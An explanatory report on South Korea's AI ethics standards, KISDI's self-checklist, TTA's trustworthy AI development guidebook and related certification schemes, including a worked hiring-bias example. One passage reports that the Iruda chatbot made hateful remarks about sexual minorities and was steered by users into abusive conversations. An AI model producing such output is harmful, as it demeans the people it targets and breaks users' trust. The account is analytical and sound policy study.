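# South Korea's AI Ethics Self-Checklist and Trustworthy AI Development Guidebook

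## What do the 2020 ethics standards and the KISDI self-checklist ask?

South Korea's National AI Ethics Standards, which the government adopted on 23 December 2020, are a short, non-binding statement of how people should build and use artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) then commissioned two voluntary tools to help companies put the standards into practice. The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state policy institute, wrote an ethics self-checklist (인공지능 윤리 자율점검표), a list of questions that organisations use to check themselves against the standards. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), the Korean standards and testing body, wrote a guidebook of technical requirements for people who build AI systems (신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발안내서). The joint ministries' *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026) has since replaced the 2020 standards, but KISDI based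 its questions on the 2020 wording.

### The standards of December 2020

The government's National AI Strategy of December 2019 had already listed ethics standards as a task. From April 2020, a research group of AI and ethics specialists compared the principles published by governments, international organisations and companies, and drafted a Korean text. Academics, companies and civic groups commented over three months. MSIT published the draft on 27 November, held a public hearing on 7 December and brought the final version before the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution on 23 December, according to MSIT's *사람이 중심이 되는 「인공지능(AI) 윤리기준」 마련* (2020).

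The text has three layers. The top layer is a single value, "humanity", which means that AI should be useful to people and should also preserve and cultivate human character. Three basic principles come below it.

The first principle is human dignity. A human being has a worth that no machine can replace, so people must develop and use AI only in ways that don't harm human life or mental and physical health. The second is the public good of society. AI should serve the well-being of as many people as possible, and people whom an information society tends to leave behind must have access to it. The third translates roughly as "fitness of technology for its purpose". People should develop and use AI as a tool for human life, and must do so ethically. This principle also calls for promoting AI development, which reflects the industry focus of the ministry that wrote the document.

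The ten core requirements form the bottom layer, and they are the part that the self-checklist takes up.

| Core requirement | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect the rights that belong equally to everyone, including those in international human rights law; do not infringe people's rights and freedoms. |
| Privacy | Protect personal privacy throughout development and use; try to minimise misuse of personal information over the system's whole life. |
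| Respect for diversity | Reflect the diversity of users; minimise bias by sex, age, disability, region, race, religion or nationality; give vulnerable groups access and try to spread the benefits evenly. |
| No harm | Do not use AI in order to injure people, directly or indirectly; try to prepare responses to its risks. |
| Public benefit | Use AI for the common interest as well as for private happiness; educate people about its good and bad effects. |
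| Solidarity | Maintain ties between social groups, consider future generations, give different parties a fair chance to take part, and try to cooperate internationally. |
| Data management | Use data only for its intended purpose; manage data quality and risk so as to minimise bias. |
| Accountability | Name who is responsible; make clear how responsibility divides among designers and developers, providers and users. |
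| Safety | Try to prevent potential dangers; try to give users a way to control the system when it plainly errs or causes harm. |
| Transparency | Try to reach a level of openness and explainability that suits the situation; tell people beforehand that a product uses AI and what risks come with it. |

A few clauses in the Korean text are worded as commands. Nobody may use AI to hurt people, and providers must give notice that AI is in use. Others, including both safety clauses and the clause on explainability, require only effort. These are harder to turn into yes-or-no checklist questions, because a team can nearly always answer that it tried.

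A second difficulty is that the requirements can conflict. A company that keeps detailed records of its training data so that others can audit them may hold personal information for longer than is good for privacy. The drafters recognized this but chose not to rank the principles. They wrote that the way to settle a conflict depends on the case, and recommended that the people a system affects, directly or indirectly, keep discussing it until they find a compromise. This is sensible in principle, but it doesn't tell a product manager with a launch date which requirement to put first.

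MSIT called the standards a moral and self-regulatory norm, not a binding law or directive, because it wanted to respect companies' autonomy, encourage AI development and adapt as technology changes. According to the preamble, the standards should not place an unfair burden on companies pursuing a legitimate profit. They apply to everyone who takes part at any stage, from government and public bodies to companies and users. According to an appendix, they do not assume an AI that is sentient and self-aware, or treat AI as a person in its own right.

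The 2020 ethics standards are deliberately general, so that each field could later use them as a foundation for its own detailed rules. On the day they were adopted, MSIT also promised practical measures: checklists for each type of actor, such as developers, providers and users, and a programme of ethics education.

### Iruda and the strategy of May 2021

A public controversy overtook those plans within weeks. In December 2020, the month the government adopted the standards, the Korean start-up Scatter Lab released a conversational chatbot called Iruda (이루다). It had become a national issue by January 2021, after it made hateful remarks about sexual minorities and some users held sexually abusive conversations with it. Critics also suspected that Scatter Lab had infringed people's privacy when it assembled the data and trained the system. The company suspended the service after about a month.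 In April, the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, imposed a surcharge and fines on Scatter Lab.

Of the ten requirements, privacy and data management cover the doubts about training data, and respect for diversity covers the hateful remarks. The users' behaviour is harder to place. The accountability requirement calls for a clear division of responsibility between users and the provider, but it doesn't indicate how to divide it when users steer a chatbot into abuse. The episode gave a concrete example of what could go wrong in a product that ordinary people had used. It is poor evidence that the standards failed, because they were only days old and Scatter Lab is very unlikely to have designed its product around them.

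The joint ministries responded on 13 May 2021 with *사람이 중심이 되는 인공지능을 위한 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (2021), a strategy for trustworthy AI that runs to 2025. They treated trustworthiness, which covers safety, explainability, transparency, robustness and fairness, as the means of carrying out the ethics standards. The strategy has three parts. The first is support for companies that build AI, including the developers' guidebook and schemes for testing and voluntary certification. The second is safer use, through better training data, special treatment of high-risk AI and impact assessments. The third is public awareness, which includes the checklists, ethics education and a forum for debate.

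The ministries thought that too few people knew about AI ethics and that too few practical measures existed. They cited the consultancy Oxford Insights, which in 2020 ranked South Korea seventh in the world for government readiness for AI but only 21st of 34 countries on a new measure of responsible use. They also cited a survey in which 55 of 456 citizens, or 12%, said they would leave an important personal decision to AI. (The survey was small, and people may be reluctant to hand over such a decision out of good judgement rather than lack of trust.) Their more practical argument was that large firms such as Kakao and Naver had written their own AI principles, while small firms lacked the staff and money to do so. In a footnote, the ministries noted that the start-up behind Iruda had raised five billion won from SoftBank and that its chief executive had appeared on a *Forbes* list of young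 leaders. This suggests that smaller companies would need help, since even a well-funded one had run into trouble.

In July 2020, the European Union released an assessment list for trustworthy AI, with 146 items in seven areas, for companies to check their own systems. The Korean ministries described the list at some length and planned a similar one based on Korea's 2020 ethics standards. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and citizens were to work out together what each group should check.

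### Who the self-checklist is for

The plan for the checklists changed between May and November 2021. In May, the ministries intended to issue the first checklist that year for AI researchers and developers, followed by separate lists for providers and users in 2022. But the draft KISDI presented that autumn was for a different audience.

MSIT held a public seminar with KISDI and TTA at a Seoul hotel on 23 November 2021 to collect opinions on the drafts. Jo reported in *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability* that the self-checklist made the three principles and ten requirements concrete for "planners, managers, and other participants" in the planning of AI products and services. The guidebook, with its technical requirements, verification items and methods, was meant for developers and researchers. Aram Moon of KISDI presented the self-checklist. The discussants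 included two professors, a lawyer from the firm Kim & Chang, representatives of an industry association and a start-up association, and the head of a consumer group. Soonil Cha, who presented TTA's guidebook later that day, was also on the panel.

The split makes sense because many of the ten requirements concern decisions made before any engineer trains a model, such as whether to build the product, whose data to use, which users to design for, and who answers for mistakes. A programmer can measure bias in a dataset but usually cannot decide, as a planner can, that the company will not use it. Solidarity and public benefit have so little technical content that they would be out of place in an engineering manual.

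The distinction between developers and planners is loose in practice. TTA's *2022 Trustworthy AI Development Guidebook* (2022), the English version of the guidebook, names "developers and planners" together as its readers, and in a small company the same people may do both jobs.

MSIT and KISDI issued the first edition in 2022 as *2022 인공지능 윤리기준 실천을 위한 자율점검표(안)*, roughly "2022 self-checklist for putting the AI ethics standards into practice (draft)". "Draft" stayed in the title after the consultation, as it did in the title of TTA's Korean guidebook that year. Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Meeting to Ensure AI Ethics* reports that in May 2023, at an MSIT meeting with officials and companies at Genesis Lab's offices in Seoul, KISDI's Moon Jung-wook again presented the self-checklist as a way for planners and operators to assess their own compliance with the standards. Neither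 this article nor Jo's account gives the number of questions or the form of the answers, so the following description of the method is based on the government's plans for the list.

### How the questions work

The joint ministries included four sample questions in their 2021 strategy, each listed with the requirements it belongs to. These show what kind of question the government had in mind at the planning stage, though KISDI may have worded its own questions differently.

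One question, under privacy and data management, is whether the company used or processed personal information to train or develop the system. Another, under diversity and public benefit, is whether the developers considered the variety of preferences in society and differences in what users can handle. A third, which the ministries assigned to accountability and transparency, is whether the company has built a framework for tracing the development process, for example by recording the sources of its training data, so that an auditor could follow it. The last, under transparency alone, is "Can you explain the AI system's results to users?"

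Most of the questions serve more than one of the ten requirements, so one weak answer can affect several of them. A team would learn nothing from counting its yeses, because "yes" means different things for different questions. For the questions on tracing and explanation, "yes" is the answer to hope for. For the question on personal information, it is neither good nor bad, and the team's main work starts once it has established that fact.

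Suppose a company is about to launch a chatbot for casual conversation, trained on messages from an older app of its own. Its product planner is answering the question about tracing the development process. The engineers can say which files they used for training, but nobody has recorded when the messages were collected or what users agreed to at the time, so the accurate answer is "no".

The planner next needs to find out what terms the old app's users accepted. If the terms covered only the running of that app, filling the gap in the records won't be enough, because the data management requirement rules out using data beyond its original purpose. The company can ask the users for new consent, retrain without their messages, or drop the product. Under the accountability requirement, it also has to decide who signs off on that choice. If it launches the product, the transparency requirement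 means telling users beforehand that they are talking to an AI and what could go wrong.

All of this can be done without advanced techniques, as long as someone asks the question early, while retraining is still affordable, and has the authority to delay a launch.

The government set no penalty for answering "no" to a checklist question. Instead, the joint ministries planned an online version that would respond to a company's answers with suggestions for improvement drawn from other cases, and a handbook that would explain the questions through real ethical controversies in Korea and abroad. They also considered making the checklist part of the voluntary certification scheme, which would have given outsiders a reason to look at the answers. Their timetable began with drafting and consultation, followed by field trials and revisions, along with a review of possible incentives for companies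 that took part.

### Later versions

The trials did take place, and participants at the May 2023 meeting heard how companies had applied the self-checklist to chatbots, writing tools and video. Asia Economy described these as on-site applications and mentioned no separate edition for any of the three fields, so its report does not show whether KISDI had rewritten the questions for them. The same report does mention versions of TTA's guidebook for public services, medicine and autonomous driving.

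The self-checklist's influence is clearer in KISDI's framework for assessing the ethical impact of AI, which KISDI published as a draft in November 2023 and in final form in 2024. Lee (2024), in *유네스코 「인공지능 윤리 권고」 이행을 위한 한국의 ‘준비도 평가’*, a brief for the Korean National Commission for UNESCO, noted that KISDI consulted UNESCO's impact assessment method but also tried to build in what Korea already had, including the self-checklist. The framework again uses the ten requirements of 2020 as its criteria.

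The procedures differ in that a company uses the self-checklist to examine its own product, while under the framework the government assesses a class of products or services. Assessors choose the class, make a basic analysis, assess the effects and write a report with policy recommendations. They consider both benefits and harms, and look for ways to increase the benefits and reduce the harms. Lee, a philosopher at Hanyang University, argued that such assessments should work as a "helper" that shows companies where they fall short and how to improve, rather than give scores. He reasoned that Korean companies would soon face stricter rules abroad, and that a score would do little to prepare them. His argument applies equally well to the self-checklist.

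### Other lists with similar names

Several Korean documents are easy to mistake for KISDI's checklist. The closest in name is the *인공지능(AI) 개인정보보호 자율점검표* (2021), also available in English as the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Personal Information Protection Self-Checklist* (2021). The privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, issued it on 31 May 2021 for developers and operators, and it covers only personal data. Some of its items are recommendations and others are duties under the Personal Information Protection Act, so a company that fails an item may be breaking the law. The industry ministry has also had an ethics checklist since June 2023, separate from KISDI's. The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission's business ethics newsletter *인공지능(AI)과 청렴윤리경영* (2024) reprinted a form with boxes for "Yes", "No" and "N/A", whose questions come from TTA's 2024 guidebook.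 The imaginary chatbot company above would have reason to use the privacy regulator's list as well as KISDI's, since its trouble began with personal messages.

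## What does the TTA guidebook ask of developers?

TTA wrote the guidebook because it thought statements such as the 2020 ethics standards were too abstract for daily engineering work. It wanted the English *Trustworthy AI development guidebook* of 2022 to give developers a list they could apply "without any additional thought or reasoning process". The guidebook's questions are far more specific than the ethics standards, but developers still have to make most of the difficult judgements themselves.

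### How TTA derived the requirements

TTA started by dividing an AI service into four components, each with its own weaknesses. Training data may be biased. A model may give unsafe results, be hard to explain or be open to attack. The system around the model may have no fallback when the model's output is wrong. The interface may leave people unable to understand what the system is doing.

TTA then divided the life of a service into five phases: planning and design, data collection and processing, model development, system implementation, and operation and monitoring. Other publications use six to eight phases. TTA condensed those of the OECD and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC to make them easier to use. It acknowledged that teams go back and forth between phases, so the order may matter little in practice.

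To choose the ethical requirements, TTA compared how international bodies describe trustworthy AI, consulted Korean experts, and matched the results to the ten core requirements of 2020. It kept the four it thought engineers could address by technical means: respect for diversity, accountability, safety and transparency. Each technical requirement in the guidebook is labeled with one or more of the four. For example, removing bias from a model falls under diversity alone, while building a safe mode falls under the other three.

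The guidebook therefore has no label for human rights, privacy, no harm, public benefit, solidarity or data management. This matters little for data management, because several of the technical requirements concern data. For privacy, TTA's *2024 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서* (2024), an edition for hiring software, refers readers to the privacy regulator's own checklist. Public benefit and solidarity have no such substitute. The 2022 text does list all ten requirements once, as suggested headings for an internal checklist on ethical problems.

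A more serious omission is the question of whether to build the system at all. TTA wrote in the introduction to the 2022 edition that a project needs review on this point, but none of the verification items covers it. A developer would have to rely on whoever filled in KISDI's self-checklist. TTA partly closed the gap in the hiring edition by adding an item (01-1b) on risks that make AI hard to use in the first place. Under this item, the team should reconsider using AI if the likely harm is extreme. TTA's examples of uses to avoid, taken from UNESCO and the EU, include social scoring and mass surveillance.

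### From requirement to method

The US standards institute NIST (2024) published an English list of the 2023 general edition's questions as part of a comparison with its own risk framework. The list has 15 requirements, which divide into 33 sub-questions and then 67 verification items. In the 2022 and 2024 editions, every sub-question and item has three boxes, for "Yes", "No" and "N/A" (not applicable). The methods appear below each item.

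Requirement 05, for example, covers abnormal data. One of its sub-questions is whether the team has looked for abnormal values, and a more specific item, 05-1b, is whether it used a technique to detect outliers in the training data. The *Trustworthy AI development guidebook* offers two techniques for the equivalent item. The Z-score is a value's distance from the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The interquartile range is the span between the first and third quartiles, and the guidebook counts any value outside it as an outlier. Followed literally, that rule would throw out about half of the data. Statisticians normally allow a margin of one and a half times the range on each side. The guidebook also gives no cut-off for the Z-score, so an engineer needs to know the technique already.

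The phases and job roles in the table come from the 2022 edition, because NIST's list has none. TTA added governance and test planning later, so the table puts them in the phase where the 2024 edition has them.

| Phase | People responsible | Requirements in the 2023 general edition |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Business decision-makers, data scientists, system operators | 01 Risk management; 02 AI governance; 03 Plan for testing trustworthiness |
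| Data collection and processing | Data providers, data scientists, domain experts | 04 Detailed information about data; 05 Inspection of abnormal data; 06 Removal of bias from training data |
| Model development | Data scientists, model developers, system engineers | 07 Security and compatibility of open-source libraries; 08 Removal of bias from the model; 09 Defence against attacks on the model; 10 Explanation of the model and its results |
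| System implementation | Model developers, system engineers | 11 Removal of bias from the implementation; 12 Safe mode and notification of problems; 13 Users' understanding of explanations |
| Operation and monitoring | Business decision-makers, model developers, system operators | 14 Traceability and change history; 15 Explanation of the service's scope and of who or what users are dealing with |

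In the planning phase, the team identifies the system's risks and their "ripple effect" (01-1a), which TTA measures by severity and frequency. The team deals with the largest risks first, then measures again to see whether they have shrunk. It also forms a governance group with suitably trained members (02-2a and 02-2b). For testing, the company needs a way for people to agree on what the system's output should be (03-2a). This matters more than in ordinary software because an AI system's output may have no single correct answer to test against.

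The data phase has the most detailed questions about bias. Under 06-3b, the company should try to recruit a varied group of data labellers, the people who mark up examples for the model to learn from. TTA suggests recruiting through crowdsourcing and then surveying the labellers to see whether their backgrounds differ. Under 06-2c, the team checks whether it has removed too many features from the data, since careless removal can itself cause bias.

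The guidebook's items on model development cover security as well as fairness. Item 09-1a covers model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. TTA cites a 2016 experiment in which researchers imitated a simple model on Amazon's cloud with 650 queries in 70 seconds. A company can limit the number of queries, or blur results close to the model's decision boundary. Items 10-1a and 10-1b cover explaining the model's results. If no explanation technique works, the team needs an alternative, such as testing whether results are repeatable and comparing error rates between groups of people.

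Under the guidebook, engineers building the full system prepare a policy for handling exceptions (12-1a), which might mean stopping a function, returning to the start screen or declining to give a decision. If a self-driving car cannot identify an obstacle, the safe response may be to hand control to the driver. On-screen explanations also need to suit the users and avoid technical terms they would struggle with (13-2b).

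Once the service is running, the operator should be able to trace how much the AI contributed to each decision (14-1a). TTA distinguishes between decisions the model makes alone, those a person makes after reviewing the model's result, and those in which the model plays only a minor part. Users should also know they are dealing with an AI (15-2a). The example in the 2022 edition is Seoul's city chatbot, which identifies itself as a chatbot when a user adds it in a messaging app.

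### Choosing which questions to answer

A company does not have to answer every item in the guidebook. In the hiring edition, TTA recommends three steps. The company first analyses the system's purpose, scope and possible harm. It then selects the requirements that fit, with advice from specialists and lawyers, and marks the others "N/A". Finally, the person in charge of each requirement leads a check of the relevant procedures, code and data, with tests or measurements where necessary. TTA also accepts qualitative judgements, and recommends that the people involved agree on these, taking the possible harm into account.

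This flexibility makes the guidebook practical for a small firm, but it also makes the results hard to compare. One company could mark five items "N/A" and another thirty, and both could still answer yes to every remaining item. An outsider would need to see the reason for each exclusion, but the checklist has no space for reasons.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

The 2022 edition has 14 requirements and 59 verification items, and the 2023 general edition has 15 and 67. (The introduction to the Korean text, TTA's *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* (2022), gives the number of requirements as 16, but the list that follows has 14.) The 2023 edition added requirements for governance and test planning, which have nine items in total, and dropped the requirement to provide confidence values, which had five. Smaller edits, including extra questions about open-source libraries and the sources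 of datasets, added a net four items.

A confidence value indicates how far a user can rely on a particular result. In 2022, TTA suggested calculating it from a model's performance and uncertainty. One way to estimate uncertainty is to give the same input to several versions of a neural network and measure the variance of their answers. TTA was already cautious about showing confidence values to users, because someone who sees two results with values of 85.8% and 87.0% may not know which to use, and someone who sees 100% may accept the result blindly. The Korean text also allowed an exception for models whose confidence is too difficult to calculate.

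These problems may explain why TTA dropped the requirement, but its removal weakens item 12-1c, which covers human intervention when a decision has large effects and high uncertainty. The 2023 edition has no separate item on measuring uncertainty, so a team could answer 12-1c without a reliable way to tell which cases are uncertain.

TTA also softened some wording. In 2022 it asked whether the team had excluded features that can cause bias, and in 2023 it asked whether the team had mitigated their impact. The newer version is easier to satisfy, but it is also more realistic, since a feature such as work experience may be both relevant to a job and unevenly spread between groups.

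The 2022 Korean text has further exceptions that the English edition omits, so someone reading only the English would think TTA stricter than it was. A team that builds on a pretrained model may keep its check for data errors to a minimum. For very large models, where nobody can realistically check all the training data for bias, TTA accepts checks on a sample. Many companies now build on a large model that someone else trained, so these exceptions could matter for a large share of products.

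### A hiring program, item by item

Suppose a company develops a program to screen job applications (the example and all its figures are invented). In a trial, the program passes 200 of 500 men (40%) and 140 of 500 women (28%), so women pass at 0.70 times the rate of men. The item numbers below come from the 2023 general edition, and the methods come from the 2022 text.

The team starts with 06-2a, on whether it analysed the data thoroughly when it chose its protected attributes. These are characteristics, such as sex, age or disability, that should not influence the result. TTA's method is to change part of the data and see how the output changes. The team switches the recorded sex on each application and finds that the scores hardly move. It then removes the field for military service, and the gap narrows. Most Korean men have to serve and women do not, so this field largely revealed each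 applicant's sex, and deleting only the "sex" column would have made little difference.

The team next needs a measure of bias to monitor (08-1b). The *Trustworthy AI development guidebook* lists five families of indicators and lets the developer choose. Parity indicators compare the pass rates of whole groups, which gives the ratio of 0.70. Equal opportunity compares pass rates among qualified applicants only. Suppose 250 of the men and 175 of the women were qualified, and everyone who passed was qualified. The program then passed 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, so this measure shows no gap.

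Which measure to trust depends on how the company decided who was qualified. If it relied on its recruiters' past decisions, any prejudice in those decisions is part of the measure. The TTA guidebook does not resolve this problem, and it sets no pass mark for any of the bias indicators. A different item mentions 95% accuracy, but only as an example of a threshold. In the United States, a common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. To reach 0.80, the program would have to pass 160 women instead of 140. The Korean company may adopt that target, choose another or set none.

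Item 08-1a covers choosing a technique to reduce the bias. The team could give some training examples more weight before training, add a correction during training, or adjust the results afterwards for applicants close to the pass mark. A team that bought the model and cannot retrain it can only adjust the results.

Under 10-3a, the team reviews whether anyone needs an explanation of the results. A rejected applicant clearly has an interest in one. But a company can answer "yes" even if it decides against giving explanations, because the item only covers whether it carried out the review. The next item, 10-3b, covers providing an explanation.

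For 12-1c, the team considers when a recruiter should step in. Losing a job opportunity is a large effect, but the item also lists high uncertainty as a reason to step in. The program may give confident scores to many of the women it rejects. If recruiters look only at uncertain cases, they will miss those women, so the team would do better to have them also review a sample of confident rejections.

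Finally, 15-2a is about telling users that they are interacting with an AI. The recruiters already know this, but the applicants, who only upload a form, may not. The wording doesn't make clear whether applicants count as users.

The company could truthfully answer "yes" to all six items and launch the program with the ratio still at 0.70. A customer who wanted to know whether the program was fair would have to ask to see the figures behind the answers and ask why the company chose that indicator.

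### Editions for particular sectors

TTA released editions for autonomous driving, medicine, and public and social services in 2023. Editions for hiring, smart policing and services based on generative AI followed in 2024. A December 2023 notice from the law firm Shin & Kim instead counted three sector editions for 2022 and three for 2023, possibly by the year TTA prepared them.

TTA worked on the hiring edition with companies that specialise in AI for interviews and recruitment, and reported that more than 700 companies in Korea had adopted AI analysis tools for hiring. TTA kept the number of requirements at 15, but the edition has 69 verification items. It also replaced the broad roles used in 2022 with job titles from a Korean IT skills framework, such as data architect and IT auditor. Some of the changes may not be specific to hiring, since TTA based the edition on the requirements of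 its 2024 guidebook.

Most of the new material is in the advice below the items. Applicants take video interviews on their own phones and webcams, so the company needs to check that different devices work. TTA recommends testing with background noise, poor lighting, and a range of accents and ages. It also suggests metamorphic testing, in which testers change an input in a way that should make no difference and check that the result stays the same. For example, they might give the same interview answers in two regional accents. Another method is to have a panel of recruitment experts judge the same test cases as the program and compare the decisions.

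Some of the advice is less well adapted to hiring. Under an item on comparing a new system with older ones, TTA notes that hiring software has no equivalent of the "510(k)" procedure, which the United States uses to clear many medical devices. TTA may have carried this remark over from the medical edition, where it would make more sense.

The hiring edition's most useful changes for the invented company concern disclosure. It treats both interviewers and interviewees as users, which settles whether applicants are included. The company would have to specify which parts of the service involve interaction with an AI (15-2a in this edition). Under a new item, 15-2b, it would also have to tell applicants whether the program or a recruiter makes the final decision.

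## Who has used the two tools, and what does their use show?

A handful of Korean companies have tried the tools, mostly at the invitation of the bodies that wrote them. The number of other companies that have tried them is unknown because no usage rate, download count or user survey could be found for either tool. 장, 노 and colleagues at the state Software Policy & Research Institute studied how companies respond to AI risks, but they used a survey of global firms by Accenture and Stanford University, which doesn't show who uses the Korean tools.

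### The company trials

The earliest known case involves Scatter Lab, the start-up behind the Iruda chatbot. In February 2022, MSIT launched an AI ethics policy forum of 30 experts, which it ran with KISDI and TTA. At the forum's June meeting, Scatter Lab presented a draft ethics checklist for chatbots and improvements to Iruda 2.0, which was then in a pilot. Minyoung Cha reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum* that the company intended to follow the checklist voluntarily.

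By the August meeting, Scatter Lab had a final draft. Wrtn Technologies presented a draft checklist for its AI writing tool, and Alchera reported on a technical check of its wildfire detection system. MSIT planned to publish model checklists that other companies could use for chatbots, crisis detection and writing, as Minyoung Cha reported in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'*.

The Scatter Lab and Wrtn checklists are probably the chatbot and writing cases that KISDI cited in May 2023 as applications of its self-checklist. If so, the general questions needed a good deal of adapting, since each company ended up with a list for its own kind of product.

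Evidence for the guidebook is similar. Asia Economy reported that at the May 2023 meeting, the chief executive of Genesis Lab, which hosted the meeting, described how his firm was applying the guidebook, and a TTA director described the use of three sector editions. MSIT and TTA also offer companies consulting on trustworthiness, according to Shin & Kim, who do not say how many clients have used it.

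Nearly all of this evidence comes from events that MSIT, KISDI and TTA organised. Named executives spoke publicly about using the tools, which is good evidence that the trials took place. There is only poor evidence that the tools changed anything, and no account mentions a product that a company delayed, retrained or dropped because of an answer. The participants also weren't typical, since Scatter Lab had a reputation to repair and the ministry was paying attention to all of them.

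There is little independent evidence about the use of either tool. *Research on institutional improvement measures to strengthen artificial intelligence ethics* (Gun-Sang Cha, 2024) lists 16 Korean guidelines related to AI ethics, including TTA's guidebook and even Scatter Lab's chatbot checklist, but not KISDI's self-checklist. One scholar's list is limited evidence, but it suggests that the self-checklist was not well known two years after its release.

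There is little sign that public bodies use the self-checklist. The Korea Institute for Advancement of Technology, a state agency, instead wrote its own ethics criteria for using AI at work, which cover managing data and checking AI output. It also received a mark as an "AI ethics compliant institution", according to *공공기관에서 AI가 만든 결과물 검증 책임은 사람에게* (HuffPost Korea, 2026).

### Objections to self-assessment

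A company that uses either tool assesses its own work, doesn't have to show its answers to anyone outside, and faces no penalty for a careless "yes". Gun-Sang Cha objected that guidelines of this kind do not bind the companies that develop or use AI. Cha proposed a general law on AI ethics and incentives for companies to take part in assessment and certification, such as tax relief, research grants and help with exports.

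MSIT defended the voluntary approach. Yeol Eom, its AI policy officer, told the August 2022 forum that companies' own efforts were crucial to making products the public could trust without holding back innovation. In May 2023, Vice Minister Park Yoon-kyu said that ethics and reliability were directly linked to companies' survival, which implies that careless companies would lose customers even without government penalties.

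The Iruda case gives this argument some support, since Scatter Lab suspended the chatbot within weeks of its release, amid public criticism. But users could read the chatbot's remarks for themselves. Market pressure is likely to be weakest where people are least able to notice the harm. For example, an applicant rejected by a hiring program cannot see how the program treated other people, let alone how its maker filled in a checklist.

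Another objection is that general questions are too abstract. KISDI and TTA responded by helping companies write lists for particular products and by publishing sector editions. But Gun-Sang Cha pointed out that separate guidelines for medicine, education and generative AI can confuse a company whose product belongs to several fields. A firm that sells a generative AI assistant to hospitals might have to consult TTA's medical and generative AI editions, the drug safety ministry's guideline on AI medical devices and the privacy regulator's checklist.

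The burden on small firms is harder to assess. The 2022 guidebook divides the work among seven kinds of staff. In a start-up of six people, one engineer may hold several of those roles and check her own decisions. TTA in effect replies that a company can mark irrelevant items "N/A" and ask for consulting. The trials don't show whether that is enough, because the companies in them had more help than most small firms would get.

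### From guidebook to standard

MSIT and TTA made the guidebook's requirements more formal on 6 December 2023, when they adopted *Requirements to enhancing trustworthiness for AI systems* (TTAK.KO-10.1497). Shin & Kim describe it as Korea's first group standard on AI trustworthiness. A group standard comes from an industry body and is not a national or international standard.

The standard's 15 requirements are those of the 2023 guidebook in the same order, except that traceability moved from fourteenth to fourth. The main change is that all 15 are now "mandatory". TTA made this change with the high-risk uses of AI named in a bill then before the National Assembly in mind. No company had to adopt the standard, but a company that claims to meet it has to satisfy every requirement. This is stricter than the guidebook, which lets a team set aside requirements it thinks do not fit.

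The standard also has a broader stated scope. It lists 12 characteristics of trustworthy AI, including privacy, whereas the guidebook labels its requirements with only four. Its life cycle has eight stages, ending with system disposal, although none of the 15 requirement titles mentions disposal. TTA aligned the standard's concepts and terms with three international documents on trustworthiness, risk management and AI terminology to make it easier to use alongside foreign standards.

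Examiners need more than a list of requirements to decide whether a company has met them, so MSIT and TTA said they would next standardise the verification process and extend the standard to particular sectors.

### What certification adds

Shin, Kwak and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *Trends of Artificial Intelligence Product Certification Programs* that outside experts should evaluate the risks of AI products and that users should learn the results. Four of the five authors worked at TTA, and Shin is the main editor of the general guidebook, so they had an interest in the conclusion.

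Shin and colleagues' comparison of four existing schemes is still useful. Under the French national testing laboratory's scheme, auditors return every year for three years after certification. Under the World Economic Forum's scheme for facial recognition, a company has to correct any major failing before it gets a certificate. A self-check has neither safeguard. But they also found that examiners and their clients mostly decided together what to test, so two products' certificates may cover rather different things.

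TTA now runs its own scheme, the Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT). The certification team and the guidebook team are in the same TTA centre, according to the description NIST published with its comparison. The certification team also advises businesses and develops testing tools. TTA's examiners are independent of the company that built the system, which is an improvement on self-assessment, but they work for the body that wrote the guidebook and may have colleagues who advised the applicant.

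There is no known total of CAT holders. Three cases show how much the object of the examination can vary:

| Holder | Date | What TTA examined |
|---|---|---|
| FortyTwoMaru, a generative AI start-up | November 2024 | LLM42, a language model, against 11 requirements |
| Gyeonggi Province | May 2026 | The province's arrangements for governing AI, in five areas |
| KT, a telecoms company | July 2026 | Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro, a closed language model for business customers, under version 2.0 of CAT |

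FortyTwoMaru was the first company to obtain a certificate for a large language model, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FortytwoMaru, First in Korea to Obtain AI Reliability Certification*. The model had to meet fewer than the standard's 15 requirements, possibly because some concern a finished service and its users.

DigitalToday reported that, for Gyeonggi's certificate, TTA judged the province's decision-making, data use, organisational culture, compliance and risk management against an international standard, ISO/IEC 38507:2022. The certificate is therefore not evidence that the province used the guidebook. It covers how the province manages AI, not whether any particular system in its offices is fair or accurate.

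KT said its certificate marked the first time that successive models in one Korean series had passed. *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’* (Yun, 2026) calls this "continuous verification" in its headline, but KT described separate certificates for two models, not TTA monitoring one model after its release.

Certification could make a practical difference for the hypothetical hiring company, whose program passed women at 0.70 times the rate of men. An examiner could ask for the figures behind each "yes" and challenge the choice of fairness measure. But the guidebook sets no pass mark for bias, so the examiner would need to find a threshold elsewhere, and a customer who saw only the certificate would not learn what it was.

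CAT also has competitors. In 2024, Gun-Sang Cha listed six Korean certificates for AI, three of them from the Korean Standards Association, and did not include CAT. Cha thought government policy did too little to promote certification. An industry association and its partners have since launched another certificate, AI-MASTER, and FortyTwoMaru now holds that one too, according to Venture Square's *FortiTumaru 'LLM42', AI-MASTER Certification Acquired*. TTA itself added a certificate for AI in manufacturing in August 2026, as 홍 (2026) reported in *TTA, 제조 특화 AX 인증 서비스 시행*.

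### Gaps against the American framework

Readers can use the comparison that NIST published in December 2024 to see what TTA's questions leave out. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations, with 72 subcategories under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. TTA's staff wrote the comparison in consultation with NIST, and MSIT funded it, so it is more a guide to matching the two documents than an outside review.

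Sixty-three of the guidebook's 67 verification items have at least one match in the NIST framework. The other four are technical: plotting the training data to spot errors, collecting data with different devices, checking whether the team removed too many features, and looking for bias in the user interface. Nineteen of the NIST framework's 72 subcategories have no match in the guidebook, and many of these concern management decisions. The table shows the gaps that matter most to a firm that builds its product on another company's large model.

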